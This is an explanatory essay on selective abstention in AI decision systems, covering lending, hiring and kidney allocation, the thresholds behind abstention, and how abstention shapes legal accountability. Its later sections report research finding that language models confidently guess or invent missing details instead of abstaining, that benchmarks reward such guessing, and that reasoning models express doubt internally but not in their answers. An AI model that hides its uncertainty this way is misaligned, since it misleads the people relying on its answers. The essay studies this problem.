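# Selective abstention in AI decision systems and its effect on legal accountability

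## What abstention is, and what accountability requires

Selective abstention means designing an automated decision system to leave some cases undecided. Researchers and companies have designed such systems for mortgage lending, job interviews, medical diagnosis and the allocation of donated kidneys, usually with the plan that a person decides the remaining cases. This division of labour raises a legal question as well as a technical one, because legal accountability mostly depends on identifying a decision and who made it.

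Suppose a lender receives 1,000 loan applications in a month. Its software approves 700, rejects 200 and returns "no decision" on the remaining 100, which a loan officer then decides. Some of the 700 borrowers will default, some of the 200 rejected applicants would have repaid, and the officer will misjudge a few of the 100. Who is accountable for the mistakes in each group?

The hundred applications that the system passed to a person are *referred cases*, and the 900 it answered itself are *decided cases*. The loan officer looks like the obvious person to hold accountable for the referred cases, but the software selected the files she saw, the lender set how confident the software had to be to decide alone, and another company may have trained it on records that contain few applicants like these. For the decided cases, there may be no obvious person to hold accountable, since nobody at the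 lender opened the files.

### An output outside the answer set

A system abstains when its output is none of the answers its designers gave it to choose from. This definition follows *Abstaining Machine Learning* (Schuster 2024), a philosophical study that starts from questions with a fixed list of full answers. For "Is this tumor malignant or benign?" the answers are "malignant" and "benign", and for "Is this person creditworthy?" they are "yes" and "no". An ordinary classifier, a program that sorts cases into classes, can output only the listed answers, while an abstaining classifier has one further output. Schuster compares that output to suspended judgment, the attitude of someone who neither believes nor disbelieves a claim.

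Fannie Mae, a company that buys home loans from American lenders, has long run an automated underwriting system that can abstain. The system, Desktop Underwriter, can return "Out of Scope" instead of a judgment for or against the loan. According to *Out of Scope Recommendations* (2009), a topic in the company's guide for lenders, this result means that the system is unable to underwrite the product, mortgage or borrower in the submission.

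A designer can keep missing evidence apart from bad evidence, so that an abstention does not count as a rejection, though a careless lender could treat it as one. *When AI Should Not Decide* (Alsayed, 2026) shows how, using an experimental evaluator of job interviews that checks each answer against three criteria. The evaluator returns "do not advance" if there is verified evidence of deficient practice on any criterion, "advance" if there is verified positive evidence on all three, and "defer" in every other case. A candidate for a programming job who never mentions testing, for example, has not shown that she tests badly. Alsayed ran the evaluator only on synthetic answers, so the results don't establish anything about real hiring.

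Several other things that a system may do look like abstention from the applicant's side.

A *refusal* happens when a rule forbids the answer, whether or not the system could produce it. *When Should Algorithms Resign?* (Bhatt and Sargeant, 2024) gives the example of a language model that refuses queries bordering on legal advice and offers general legal information instead. The model would refuse these queries even if it were confident of the right answer.

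*Referral* means sending an abstained case to a person for decision. Abstention can occur without referral, and industry terms do not reliably show whether either has occurred. For example, Desktop Underwriter can return the result "Refer with Caution". Fannie Mae's *Refer with Caution* (2019) explains that this result means the loan carries more risk than the company accepts for loans through that system. The result is therefore a rejection, not an abstention, although the lender may still underwrite the loan by hand.

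The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which insures mortgages in the United States, uses a system that is harder to classify. According to the guide to FHA's TOTAL Mortgage Scorecard, the scorecard and the lender's software together either find the borrower's credit and capacity to repay acceptable or refer the application to a human underwriter. FHA policy bars lenders from denying an insured mortgage solely because of the scorecard's risk assessment, so the system never rejects an application automatically. The referred applications presumably include both borrowers the software rates as bad risks and borrowers it cannot classify. For the bad risks, the software refers the application because a rule bars it from rejecting them, so the output is a refusal under the definition above. Both kinds of application get the same "refer" label, although an underwriter would want to know which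 kind she is reviewing.

An *error message* means that the system could not begin to assess the case. Fannie Mae's *Resolving Common Desktop Underwriter DU Error Codes* covers faults such as a credit agency leaving out the borrower type, or three borrowers appearing on a credit report that allows only two. The lender corrects the data and resubmits. Errors and abstentions can look similar, since missing information is also a good reason to abstain, but a system that abstains has assessed the case without reaching an answer.

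A *warning* does not change the system's answer. Desktop Underwriter attaches "potential red flag" messages to some files, for instance when a borrower has frozen a credit report or a lender has resubmitted the same loan unusually often. Fannie Mae's *DU Underwriting Findings Report* (2022) states that these messages affect neither the recommendation nor the lender's responsibility for accurate information. A low-confidence warning works the same way, but it reports the system's uncertainty about its own prediction. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) calls it selective friction when an uncertain prediction is shown under a yellow flag, and selective abstention when the prediction is withheld from the person who decides. In this version of abstention, the model still computes a prediction, but the loan officer never sees it.

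Plain *delay* involves no output. An application that arrives on Saturday and waits for Monday's run will get its answer from the same system on the same information. After an abstention, waiting does not help, because somebody has to take the case elsewhere or bring it back with more information. Abstention and delay often occur together, and Sargeant and colleagues expect longer processing times for the loan applicants whom abstention sends to manual review.

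### What happens to the case afterwards

The definition of abstention does not specify where an abstained case goes. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) presents a model with three outputs, YES, NO and TBD, and lists several destinations for a TBD: human review, a policy engine (software that applies fixed rules), the collection of more evidence, or some other conservative fallback. The model carries out none of these itself, so whoever installs it has to choose where TBD cases go.

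Most people think of abstention as sending a case to human review, and most of the legal argument concerns that review. Requesting more evidence may serve the applicant better. A lender whose software cannot classify a self-employed borrower could ask for another year of accounts and run the application again, and the second run might approve the loan without any person exercising judgment. Schuster cites earlier work by Campagner and colleagues that recommends abstention partly because it helps identify which cases need further or more precise information.

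Some systems fall back on a default when they abstain, without involving a person. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) deals with systems that rank and recommend, where abstention often means using a standard ranking or withholding an automated intervention.

Sometimes a system that abstains supplies no action at all. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), a study of how to allocate kidneys from deceased donors, tests a hypothetical audit of its models' rules. Under the audit, "decide" keeps the action that the model learned, "deviate" supplies the opposite action, and "defer" supplies none. Of 20,181 kidneys for which the models had originally reached an action, 2,710 fell back to deferral, and 2,697 of those were left with no usable action. These results are only calculations, but in a hospital a donated kidney does not keep for long, and it could go to waste unless somebody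 was ready to take over the decision.

The share of cases on which a system abstains is weak evidence of how well the whole arrangement works. *READY or Not* (2026), on the deployment of AI agents in companies, points out that this rate doesn't measure what happens to the deferred cases. Suppose two lenders have the same abstention rate. One has two experienced officers for its hundred deferred files, and the other lets a deferred file lapse if nobody has opened it within thirty days. Many of the second lender's deferred applicants are in effect rejected without anyone having decided to reject them.

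### Accountability as a relationship

People often call an organisation "accountable" as praise, meaning that they find it open, fair or well run, but accountability in this sense is hard to test. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, the political scientist Mark Bovens distinguishes this virtue from a narrower sense, accountability as a mechanism, meaning an arrangement in which somebody can hold an actor to account. The mechanism is the sense that matters for legal purposes, because one can check whether it exists.

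In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor, which may be a person or an organisation, and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or a professional tribunal. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. A relationship must have all of these elements to count as accountability.

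The lender roughly meets this test when a rejected applicant complains to an ombudsman. The lender has to explain why it rejected her, the ombudsman can question its reasons and find them inadequate, and the lender may have to put things right or suffer bad publicity. Bovens holds that the possibility of consequences, even if none follow, separates being held to account from merely providing information. He also counts informal consequences, since many ombudsmen obtain redress without any formal power to impose sanctions.

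Accountability requires more than transparency or control. Publishing the system's error rates is a form of transparency, which helps a forum do its work but does not create one. Control is broader than accountability because it includes orders, incentives and rules that direct conduct beforehand without requiring anyone to explain it afterwards. Abstention on its own is a kind of control. It limits what the machine does but leaves open whether anyone must later justify the result.

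A record of approval also falls short of an account. In *Where Accountability Lives*, Farrag and Saber (2026) studied how companies document the approval of code written by AI agents. They point out that an approval records that a party with authority acted, but not what that party understood. A loan officer's click on "approve" likewise gives the ombudsman a name and a time, but the reasons have to come from elsewhere.

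### Where accountability, liability, responsibility and authority come apart

In everyday speech, the person who decided, the person to blame and the person who pays are usually the same. Public administration routinely separates these roles. Suppose an official in a benefits ministry who has the power to settle claims rejects a valid one without reading it.

The official had *authority*, the recognised power to settle the case. The ministry may bear the *liability*, a legal duty to compensate for harm or to suffer a penalty for it. Bovens notes that most Western countries accept that organisations themselves can be liable, usually including public bodies, except for criminal liability. The minister is *accountable* to parliament, and in the British or Dutch system has to explain the failure there even without having heard of the claimant. *Moral responsibility*, in the sense of deserving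 blame for what one did, lies mostly with the official. If the minister had cut so many staff that nobody had time to read the files, a good part of the blame would shift to the minister.

Liability is therefore only one possible consequence of being held accountable. A minister may resign over the affair without owing anyone money. A forum also does not always pursue the person most at fault. Bovens describes a "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a decision that outsiders cannot work out who did what. Courts and other legal forums often avoid this problem by holding the organisation accountable, so they do not have to identify the individual. Bovens thinks it is morally more adequate to judge each official by their actual contribution, but this takes much more work.

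An abstaining system adds hands. Four parties matter in what follows:

- The *developer* trains the system and builds in the option to abstain.
- The *deployer* is the organisation that uses the system on real cases, here the lender.
- The *reviewer* is the person who receives a referred case.
- The *affected person* is the applicant, patient or claimant who lives with the result.

One organisation can be both developer and deployer, as when a bank builds its own scoring model. When they are separate, both help determine whether the system abstains. In Chandrasekaran's design, for example, the developer's model produces probabilities for YES, NO and TBD, while the deployer sets the thresholds, the levels of confidence below which a case counts as undecided. The deployer can change these thresholds without retraining the model. A forum that wanted to know why a particular file reached the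 loan officer might therefore have to question both.

Scholars disagree about whether abstention increases or reduces accountability. One claim is that it preserves accountability because hard cases stay with people who can give reasons and whom a forum can question. *AllotNet* (2026), a model for allocating humanitarian aid, has a similar rationale for its rule that the system may queue cases for human review but may not reject anyone on its own. The rule is meant to leave the final decision with someone who can be asked to explain it.

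The opposing claim is that abstention narrows accountability, because it shifts blame for hard cases to reviewers and leaves the machine's confident answers unexamined. Work on consumer credit by Sargeant and colleagues gives this claim some support. They argue that abstention creates an automated track and a manual one, and that applicants on the manual track face longer waits and decisions that vary by loan officer.

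## How a system decides when to abstain

In most abstaining systems, a model estimates how likely its best answer is to be right, and the system abstains when the estimate falls below a threshold. The right threshold depends on the harm a mistake would do and the burden of sending the case elsewhere. The engineer C. K. Chow worked out this relationship in 1957 for machines that read printed characters, and returned to it in a 1970 paper on the tradeoff between errors and rejections.

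### Chow's rule

Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs *E*, and a referral costs *R*. For a given application, let *p* be the chance that the system's best answer is wrong. Answering costs *p × E* on average over many such applications, while referring costs *R* each time. Answering is therefore at least as cheap as referring when

*p × E ≤ R*, which is the same as *p ≤ R/E*.

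Under Chow's rule, a system should answer only when its chance of error is at most *R/E*, where *R* is the cost of a referral and *E* is the cost of an error. Only the ratio matters, so a lender whose costs both double keeps the same threshold. If a referral costs at least half as much as an error, a yes-or-no system should never abstain, because the likelier of two answers is never more than 50% likely to be wrong.

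Some researchers, including Sargeant and colleagues, set the threshold using Shannon entropy, a measure of uncertainty, instead of confidence. For a yes-or-no question, entropy runs from 0 bits, when the model gives one answer a probability of 100%, to 1 bit, when it gives each answer 50%. With two possible answers, switching to entropy changes only the units. A confidence of 90% corresponds to about 0.47 bits, so a system that abstains when confidence is below 90% would abstain in the same cases if it used entropy above 0.47 bits.

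The simple version of the rule treats all errors alike, but few lenders would. Suppose a lender loses $10,000 when it approves a borrower who defaults, loses $1,000 in profit when it rejects one who would have repaid, and spends $500 on each referral. By the same comparison of costs, the system should approve when the chance of default is at most 5%, reject when it is at least 50%, and refer everything in between.

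Those figures leave out what a wrongful rejection costs the applicant. If the lender also counted $4,000 for the applicant's loss, a wrongful rejection would cost $5,000, and the system should reject only when the chance of default is at least 90%. Applicants with a chance of default between 50% and 90% would then go to a loan officer instead of being rejected automatically, although the model's predictions would be the same. Setting the threshold therefore requires someone at the lender to decide whose losses count.

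### What the lender gains, and when it loses

Two quantities describe how a threshold performs. *Coverage* is the share of all cases that the system decides itself, and the *selective error rate* is the share of those decided cases that it gets wrong. A stricter threshold lowers coverage, and it should also lower the selective error rate if the system is wrong more often on low-confidence cases. Neither number is very informative on its own, because a system could reach a very low selective error rate by deciding only its ten easiest cases.

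In a simplified version of the earlier example of the lender with 1,000 applications, every error costs $5,000 and every referral costs $100 in staff time. Loan officers also make mistakes, and if they err on 8% of referred cases, each referral adds $400 in expected error costs. The full cost of a referral is then $500, so *R/E* is 10%, and the system should decide alone only when it is at least 90% confident.

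Suppose that at this threshold the system decides 800 applications, gets 24 (3%) of them wrong, and refers the other 200 to the officers. The officers get 16 of those wrong, whereas the system would have got 50 wrong. The last row below shows the result if the officers instead err on 30% of the referred cases.

| Arrangement | System's errors | Officers' errors | All errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
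| System decides all 1,000 | 74 | 0 | 74 | $370,000 |
| 200 referred, officers err on 8% | 24 | 16 | 40 | $220,000 |
| 200 referred, officers err on 30% | 24 | 60 | 84 | $440,000 |

Abstention nearly halves the errors in the second row and increases them in the third. The system behaves identically in both rows, so the benefit depends entirely on how often the officers err. In this example, abstention reduces errors only if the officers err on fewer than 25% of the referred files, and it saves money only if they err on fewer than 23%.

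A lender could easily be in the third row without knowing it. If it measured its officers' 8% error rate on an ordinary mix of files, the rate is probably higher on the difficult files the system refers to them. Sargeant and colleagues add another reason for doubt, which they apply to predictions of reoffending as well as to credit. The officer can't see whether an applicant will repay any more than the model can. She may be able to telephone an employer or read a letter that the model cannot use, but if she has only the same file, it isn't obvious why she should do better. If officers err on 30% of these files, a referral costs $1,600, and Chow's rule would set the threshold at 68% confidence instead of 90%.

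The table also shows that error counts and rates can be misleading. In the third row, 60 of the 84 errors are recorded against officers, who handled a fifth of the cases. Even in the second row, where the arrangement works well, the officers' error rate is 8% and the system's is 3%. A manager comparing these rates would conclude that the officers were less reliable, although the system would have got 25% of the officers' files wrong.

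### Building in the option to abstain

Engineers have several ways of giving a system this option, and they differ in what the deployer can rely on afterwards.

The simplest method adds a rejection step after a finished model without changing the model. Schuster calls this *attached* abstention. The model produces a confidence score, and a separate rule compares it with the threshold. A lender can attach such a step to a model it bought from someone else, and can move the threshold whenever its costs change. Chow's rule is guaranteed to give the lowest average cost achievable with the same information only if the scores are true probabilities.

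A system can base its decision to abstain on a score other than the model's own probability. Rabanser's doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), uses copies of the model saved at intervals during training. The system runs a new case through all of them and treats disagreement among them as a sign that the final answer is unreliable. This doesn't require changing the model's design or training objective, but somebody must have kept the copies, so a lender that receives only the finished model cannot add this method later.

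In *merged* abstention, the other type that Schuster distinguishes, the model learns during training when to abstain. The training procedure might set a penalty of one point for a wrong answer and a tenth of a point for abstaining, and adjust the model to keep the total low. The model can then learn which kinds of case it handles badly, without depending on a score designed for another purpose. But because it learns this from its training cases, it may not recognise a new kind of difficulty. The penalty for abstaining may also be fixed once training ends, in which case a lender whose staff costs have doubled must retrain the model or keep the old trade-off.

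Some designs, including Chandrasekaran's model with adjustable thresholds, avoid that last problem. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) states the reward for abstaining in one sentence of the prompt and varies that reward between 0.2 and 0.8 during training. The aim is a model whose willingness to answer changes with the stakes the user describes.

*Learning to defer* takes account of who receives the case, which attached and merged thresholds need not do. The system estimates its own chance of being right and the reviewer's, and refers a case only when the reviewer's advantage is worth the cost. Suppose the lender's system is 80% confident about each of two files, so deciding either one itself has an expected cost of $1,000. On the first, from a self-employed applicant, the loan officer is usually right 95% of the time, and a referral would cost $350. On the second, for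 an unusual type of property, she is right only 70% of the time, and a referral would cost $1,600. Chow's rule with an average referral cost of $500 would send her both files, while a system that had learned to defer would send her only the first.

Developers need past cases that the reviewers decided and whose true outcome is known, and enough of them to estimate where the reviewers are strong and where they are weak. These estimates describe those reviewers under the conditions in which they worked. If an experienced officer retires, or the number of files per day doubles, the system will keep referring cases based on outdated estimates.

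*Conformal prediction* is the only one of the four methods with a guarantee that holds even when the model's scores are poor. It produces a set of answers rather than one. The lender takes past applications not used in training and records how unlikely each actual outcome was according to the model. It then sets a cutoff so that 90% of those outcomes were no more unlikely than the cutoff. For a new application, the system keeps every answer that is within the cutoff. If only one answer remains, the system gives it, and if both remain, it abstains. As long as new applications come from the same population as the old ones, at least 90% of the sets will contain the true answer on average.

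The 90% guarantee covers all cases together, so the error rate among decided cases can be higher than 10%. Suppose 400 of the lender's 1,000 sets contain both "will repay" and "will default". Those 400 cannot be wrong. If 100 sets miss the truth, all of them are among the 600 applications with a single answer, and about 17% of the decided cases are wrong. The guarantee also doesn't apply to any particular applicant or group of applicants. Other statistical methods directly limit the error rate among decided cases, but a lender that wants this assurance has to ask for such a method specifically.

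### Confident errors and poor calibration

A threshold can only catch mistakes that the system makes with low confidence. For example, an applicant's employer may have collapsed last week, but if her records show ten years of steady salary and the model is 98% confident that she will repay, no sensible threshold would send her file to an officer. The system made all 24 errors among the lender's decided cases with at least 90% confidence. The other methods miss this kind of error too. A model with learned abstention will answer if the file resembles ones it got right in training, a system that has learned to defer will keep the file because it estimates its own accuracy as higher than the officer's, and a conformal set will contain only the wrong answer.

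The number of such errors depends partly on *calibration*, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. A calibrated model that is 95% confident on each of 500 files gets about 475 right. A model that is equally confident but gets only 425 right is 85% reliable on those files. Under the lender's 90% threshold, all 500 should have gone to an officer, but none did because the stated confidence was above the threshold. Sargeant and colleagues note that neural networks can be accurate but poorly calibrated, and that developers rarely assess calibration. A model can also be calibrated across the whole population but badly calibrated for a group within it.

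Calibration is hard to measure in lending because the lender learns whether an applicant will repay only if it makes the loan. The applications that the system confidently rejects therefore usually have no outcome to compare with the prediction.

A developer who has outcomes can often repair overconfidence by rescaling the scores, so that files once scored at 95% are now scored at 85%. But such rescaling doesn't change the order in which files are ranked, and Rabanser shows that calibration alone cannot fix errors in that ranking. The lender's system would get 74 of 1,000 applications wrong. In an extreme case, a model with that error rate could assign 92.6% confidence to every file and be perfectly calibrated overall. It would be useless for abstention, because every file would clear the 90% threshold and the system would decide them all. A model with a perfect ranking would put its 74 mistakes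 at the bottom of the list, and referring the lowest 200 files would leave no errors among the other 800. Rabanser calls the distance between a real system and this ideal the selective classification gap, and divides it into five sources of error.

Even a well-calibrated model that ranks cases well is reliable only to the extent that present cases resemble past ones. In a recession, borrowers who look safe on paper start to default, but the model's scores and thresholds stay the same. The conformal guarantee also no longer holds, because new applications don't come from the same population as the ones the lender set aside.

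### Why language models guess

A loan classifier can abstain only if its designers add that option. A language model can write "I don't know" at any time, but it often confidently states a falsehood instead, which researchers call a hallucination. In one test, an open language model gave a different wrong date each of the three times it was asked for a researcher's birthday, even though the prompt requested an answer only if the model knew the date.

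*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that hallucination begins in pretraining, when a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts follow patterns, but a model has to see others, such as birthdays, repeatedly before it can get them right. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to be wrong on at least 20% of birthdays, even if the text contains no mistakes.

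Later training could teach a model to abstain on such questions, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use to compare models discourage this. Most of these tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. A model that guesses a birthday has roughly a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while a model that writes "I don't know" has no chance. Abstaining is therefore never the best choice, however little the model knows. In Chow's terms, abstaining carries the same penalty as an error. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, though its scoring guide may still rate "I don't know" below a passable answer that contains a hallucination.

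Their remedy is to announce a confidence level *t* in the question and to subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, with one point for a right answer and zero for "I don't know". A model whose chance of being right is *c* then scores, on average,

*c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only when *c* is greater than *t*. The penalty is 1 point at *t* = 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. This is Chow's rule again with different units. At 90%, abstaining gives up one point compared with a right answer and an error gives up ten, which is the same ratio as the lender's $500 and $5,000.

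*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed version of the argument, adds evidence that grading on accuracy favours the wrong models. On a set of factual questions called SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy than its GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answers almost everything and is wrong more than three quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini abstains often and makes far fewer errors. When the questions state how errors and abstentions count, GPT-5-mini scores higher.

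In one test of a simple rejection step added to existing models, four models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic each answered 4,326 questions twice, judged whether their two answers to each question agreed, and abstained if they did not. Errors fell for all four models, but so did accuracy, because some of the discarded answers were right. A developer competing on accuracy would therefore have a reason to leave the step out.

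A check of this kind would have caught the three birthdays. It would do less well on another of the 2025 examples, in which a model had to count the letter D in "DEEPSEEK". Over ten trials the model answered 2 or 3, when the correct number is 1. Two wrong answers could easily agree, and the check would then miss the error.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" places much of the blame for models guessing instead of abstaining on tests and leaderboards that reward guessing. Three of its four authors gave OpenAI as their affiliation, and developers don't have to train for those tests. They can reward abstention in their own training. The paper is convincing that the tests encourage guessing, but it is harder to say how much of the guessing they explain.

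### Measuring whether language models abstain

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Meta, was the largest early test of the problem. It combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer, mixed with answerable ones so that a model cannot do well by always abstaining. The unanswerable questions fall into six groups: the answer is unknown to anyone, the premise is false, the information is out of date, the matter is subjective, the background lacks a necessary detail, or the user's intention is unclear. In one example, a dog needs 5 mg of a drug per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give without mentioning the dog's weight. The researchers made unanswerable versions of some mathematics and science questions by deleting the background and keeping the final question.

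One study tested 20 models and measured recall, the proportion of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one dataset of known unknowns to nearly zero on MediQ, a medical dataset. Increasing model size from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) hardly improved recall. Models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the versions without it, and the decline appeared even in mathematics and science, the subjects this training targets. These models often invented the missing detail, and sometimes they expressed doubt in their written reasoning but not in their final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models fail to abstain even when they register internally that a problem is unsolvable.

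A simple instruction describing the situations in which the model should not answer made it abstain more often, without a large increase in needless abstentions. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that the instruction addresses the model's underlying inability to reason about uncertainty, but a deployer might reasonably care more about the outcome.

The scores need some caution. Another language model decided which responses counted as abstentions, and Kirichenko and colleagues report that it agreed with human labels 88% of the time. *TIAR* (2026), which presents a method for training models to abstain, reports 82.3% for the same judge. Because the judge is wrong at least one time in nine, small differences between models mean little. The benchmark also counts answers with caveats and answers to only part of the question as abstentions. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025.

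Newer measurements suggest that more recent models still have this problem. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested six leading models that interpret images and instructions for robots, with 6,069 image-instruction pairs. When the instruction referred to an object that was not there, the models abstained 41.3% of the time. When it could have referred to more than one object, such as "pass me the cup" when there are two cups on the table, they abstained 2.6% of the time. Within OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family, larger models abstained about as often as smaller ones, and more reasoning effort again led to less abstention.

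One objection is that these questions are artificial. A lender's model will rarely receive an application that has no possible answer, but will often receive one that has an answer the model cannot work out. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* raises the same objection to AbstentionBench, which does not separate the two cases. The paper's own model learned to abstain on problems that had answers but were too hard for it. *PhantomBench* (2026) partly answers the objection. It tests models on concepts that do not exist and finds that their behaviour there reliably predicts how they treat real but rare ones. An unusual loan application is arguably closer to a rare concept than to a nonexistent one, though none of these studies tested loan decisions.

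Developers also publish guidance on how their models should behave when unsure. Kalai and colleagues summarise OpenAI's guidance as ranking a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. They call this ranking vague, and it is compatible with any threshold, whether the model abstains below 10% confidence or below 99%. A lender that wanted a 90% threshold would have to set it itself, for instance by stating the nine-point penalty in the prompt, and then check on its own files whether the model abstains more often when the penalty goes up.

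## What it means that the correct answer is not known

When a lender's system abstains at 60% confidence, the loan officer can't tell from that figure why confidence is low. The applicant's records may contain evidence both for and against repayment, or she may be unlike anybody in the training data. Another model with the same overall accuracy might have made a high-confidence prediction about her. It may be too early for anyone to know whether she will repay, or the lender's staff may disagree about what "creditworthy" means. A person with more information can resolve some of these problems, but with others the officer is no more likely to be right than the system.

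### Ambiguous, missing and conflicting evidence

A system faces *ambiguity*, in Schuster's terms, when more than one answer looks likely for the same case. One of her examples is a classifier that judges tumours from two measurements. In the training data, the measurements of malignant and benign tumours partly overlap, so a new tumour in the overlap could be either. A doctor with only those two measurements would do no better than the classifier. But the tumour is already either malignant or benign, and the doctor may find out which by ordering another test.

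Evidence can also be missing, in which case Alsayed's interview evaluator defers instead of rejecting the candidate. To test such rules, Alsayed had a language model write 540 answers to interview questions for jobs in software engineering, customer support and operations. Some answers showed good practice, some showed bad practice, and some left out information that an assessor would need for either conclusion. Alsayed held back 216 of them for a final test, fixed the decision rules, and then compared four methods:

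- *Scoring only* gives the answer a score from 1 to 4 on each of three criteria. An average of at least 3 advances the candidate, an average of 1.5 or less rejects her, and anything in between leads to a deferral.
- *Evidence-aware* evaluation labels the evidence on each criterion as positive, negative or insufficient.
- *Traceability* adds a check that the quotation behind each label really occurs in the candidate's answer.
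- The *integrated* method also compares three phrasings of the same answer. If the phrasings have the same substance, all three must lead to the same decision, or the system defers all of them.

| Method | Coverage | Decisions that disagreed with the reference | Deferrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring only | 71.30% | 3 of 154 (1.95%) | 62 |
| Evidence-aware | 92.59% | 9 of 200 (4.50%) | 16 |
| Traceability | 90.28% | 8 of 195 (4.10%) | 21 |
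| Integrated | 85.19% | 7 of 184 (3.80%) | 32 |

The reference was a separate set of judgments that Alsayed prepared with the help of AI. Scoring alone disagreed with it least, but deferred 62 answers, compared with only 22 in the reference, so at least 40 of those deferrals were for answers that had a decision in the reference. The evidence-aware method had the opposite fault. Seven of its nine disagreements involved answers that were meant to leave information out, and in six of those seven it advanced a candidate who was not advanced in the reference. Missing evidence mostly worked in the candidate's favor here, although people usually worry that it will count against her.

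Comparing the phrasings did little good in the final test. It led to 11 extra deferrals, and 10 of the withheld decisions had agreed with the reference. Those 10 came from five answers. For each answer, two phrasings had led to "advance" and the third to a deferral, so the rule withheld a decision on all three.

These results don't show which method would choose better employees. The study involved no real candidates, and no occupational expert checked the reference judgments. The same family of models wrote the answers and most of the reference judgments, so agreement between them may only reflect shared tendencies. The counts are also small, and the 216 answers come from just 24 scenarios. On an earlier batch of the same size, the evidence-aware method disagreed with the reference in 13.1% of its decisions, nearly three times the rate in the final test.

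More evidence may not help when there is already good evidence on both sides. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) tested what language models do in this situation. The models judged factual claims against a set of evidence and could return "supports", "refutes", "not enough information" or "conflicting". One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about prolonged use of N-95 masks by patients with lung disease. The dataset labels the claim as conflicting, but a panel of three models returned "refutes" with an average confidence of 96%.

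The panel picked a side on 28 of 150 such claims (18.7%). Four newer models, each judging alone, picked a side on 21.3% to 48.0% of them. These rates are probably low, since Xu's prompt described the "conflicting" label in detail and gave three examples of it. With a plainer prompt that only named and briefly explained the four labels, each of the newer models picked a side on roughly 60% of the claims.

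A confidence threshold would miss many of these errors. On 16 of the panel's 28 errors, average confidence was at least 90%, enough to clear the lender's threshold in the earlier example. Asking about the evidence directly worked better. In a fresh conversation, Xu asked the models whether the evidence contained material support and material refutation. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 each found both in nearly two thirds of the conflicting claims on which they had picked a side, but rarely where a one-sided verdict had been right. These two models could therefore often detect the conflict when asked, though this doesn't prove that they took account of it when they gave their verdicts. The question did not work reliably on the other two models.

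Making the models list the evidence on each side before giving a verdict helped three of the four, but it also introduced new errors. GPT-5.6 Terra picked a side on 17 fewer conflicting claims but wrongly labeled 11 more one-sided claims as conflicting. A person could handle the face-mask claim better by splitting it into one claim about healthy people and another about patients with lung disease, which a system cannot do if it has to choose one of four labels for the whole claim.

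### Cases unlike the training data

An *outlier* is a case so different from the training data that predictions about it are likely to be unreliable. Schuster imagines a classifier of dog breeds that receives a picture of a cat. None of its listed answers is correct, but an ordinary classifier must still divide its probability among the breeds and may be very confident in one of them. A separate check can detect the cat before the classifier runs by measuring how far the picture is from the training pictures. A dog in the snow is a harder case if all the training pictures were taken in summer. The correct breed is on the list, but none of the training pictures shows a dog against that background.

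People often handle outliers better than the model does. Nearly everyone can recognise a cat, and someone who knows dogs will recognise a Labrador in any weather. A loan officer who has worked abroad may understand a foreign payslip unlike anything in the lender's records, because she has experience that the model lacks. An officer who has never seen such a payslip may do no better than the model. Developers can also learn from outliers how to improve the system, for instance by adding winter pictures to the training data.

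### When equally good models disagree

Developers usually train several possible models and deploy one. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) studied how this choice affects individuals in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*. They trained 100 models of the same simple type on different random samples of COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending that researchers often use to study fairness. All 100 models predicted that one person would reoffend, but they were evenly split on another. Any one of them would have given a definite prediction for the second person, with no sign that half of the models predicted the opposite.

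Cooper and colleagues measure this with *self-consistency*, the chance that two models from the same training process agree about a person. If *B* models make a prediction, and *B*₀ of them choose one answer and *B*₁ the other, self-consistency is

1 − 2*B*₀*B*₁ / (*B*(*B* − 1)).

Self-consistency is 1 when the models are unanimous and about 0.5 when they split evenly. With 101 models of a more flexible type, about half the people in the COMPAS test set had a self-consistency below 0.7, so at most 82 of the 101 models agreed about each of them. For nearly a quarter of the people, it was close to 0.5, so their predictions were essentially arbitrary.

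Unlike calibration, self-consistency compares models' predictions with one another and not with actual outcomes, so a hundred models can agree and all be wrong. Low self-consistency is still a reason to abstain. In Cooper and colleagues' method, the models vote, and the system gives an answer only if self-consistency reaches a chosen minimum. With 101 models and a minimum of 0.75, at least 87 have to agree.

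On Old Adult, a dataset about income, a single model was wrong 17% of the time on average. With voting and abstention, the error rate fell to 8% on the cases the system decided and was close to 40% on the cases it withheld. Disagreement between models was therefore a sign of bad predictions, whereas abstaining when phrasings disagreed, in Alsayed's final test, mostly removed decisions that matched the reference. The drawback is that the system can abstain too often. On COMPAS, the same minimum would have withheld almost half the cases. Averaging groups of models before the vote reduces abstentions, but on Old Adult it raised the error rate among decided cases from 8% to 14%.

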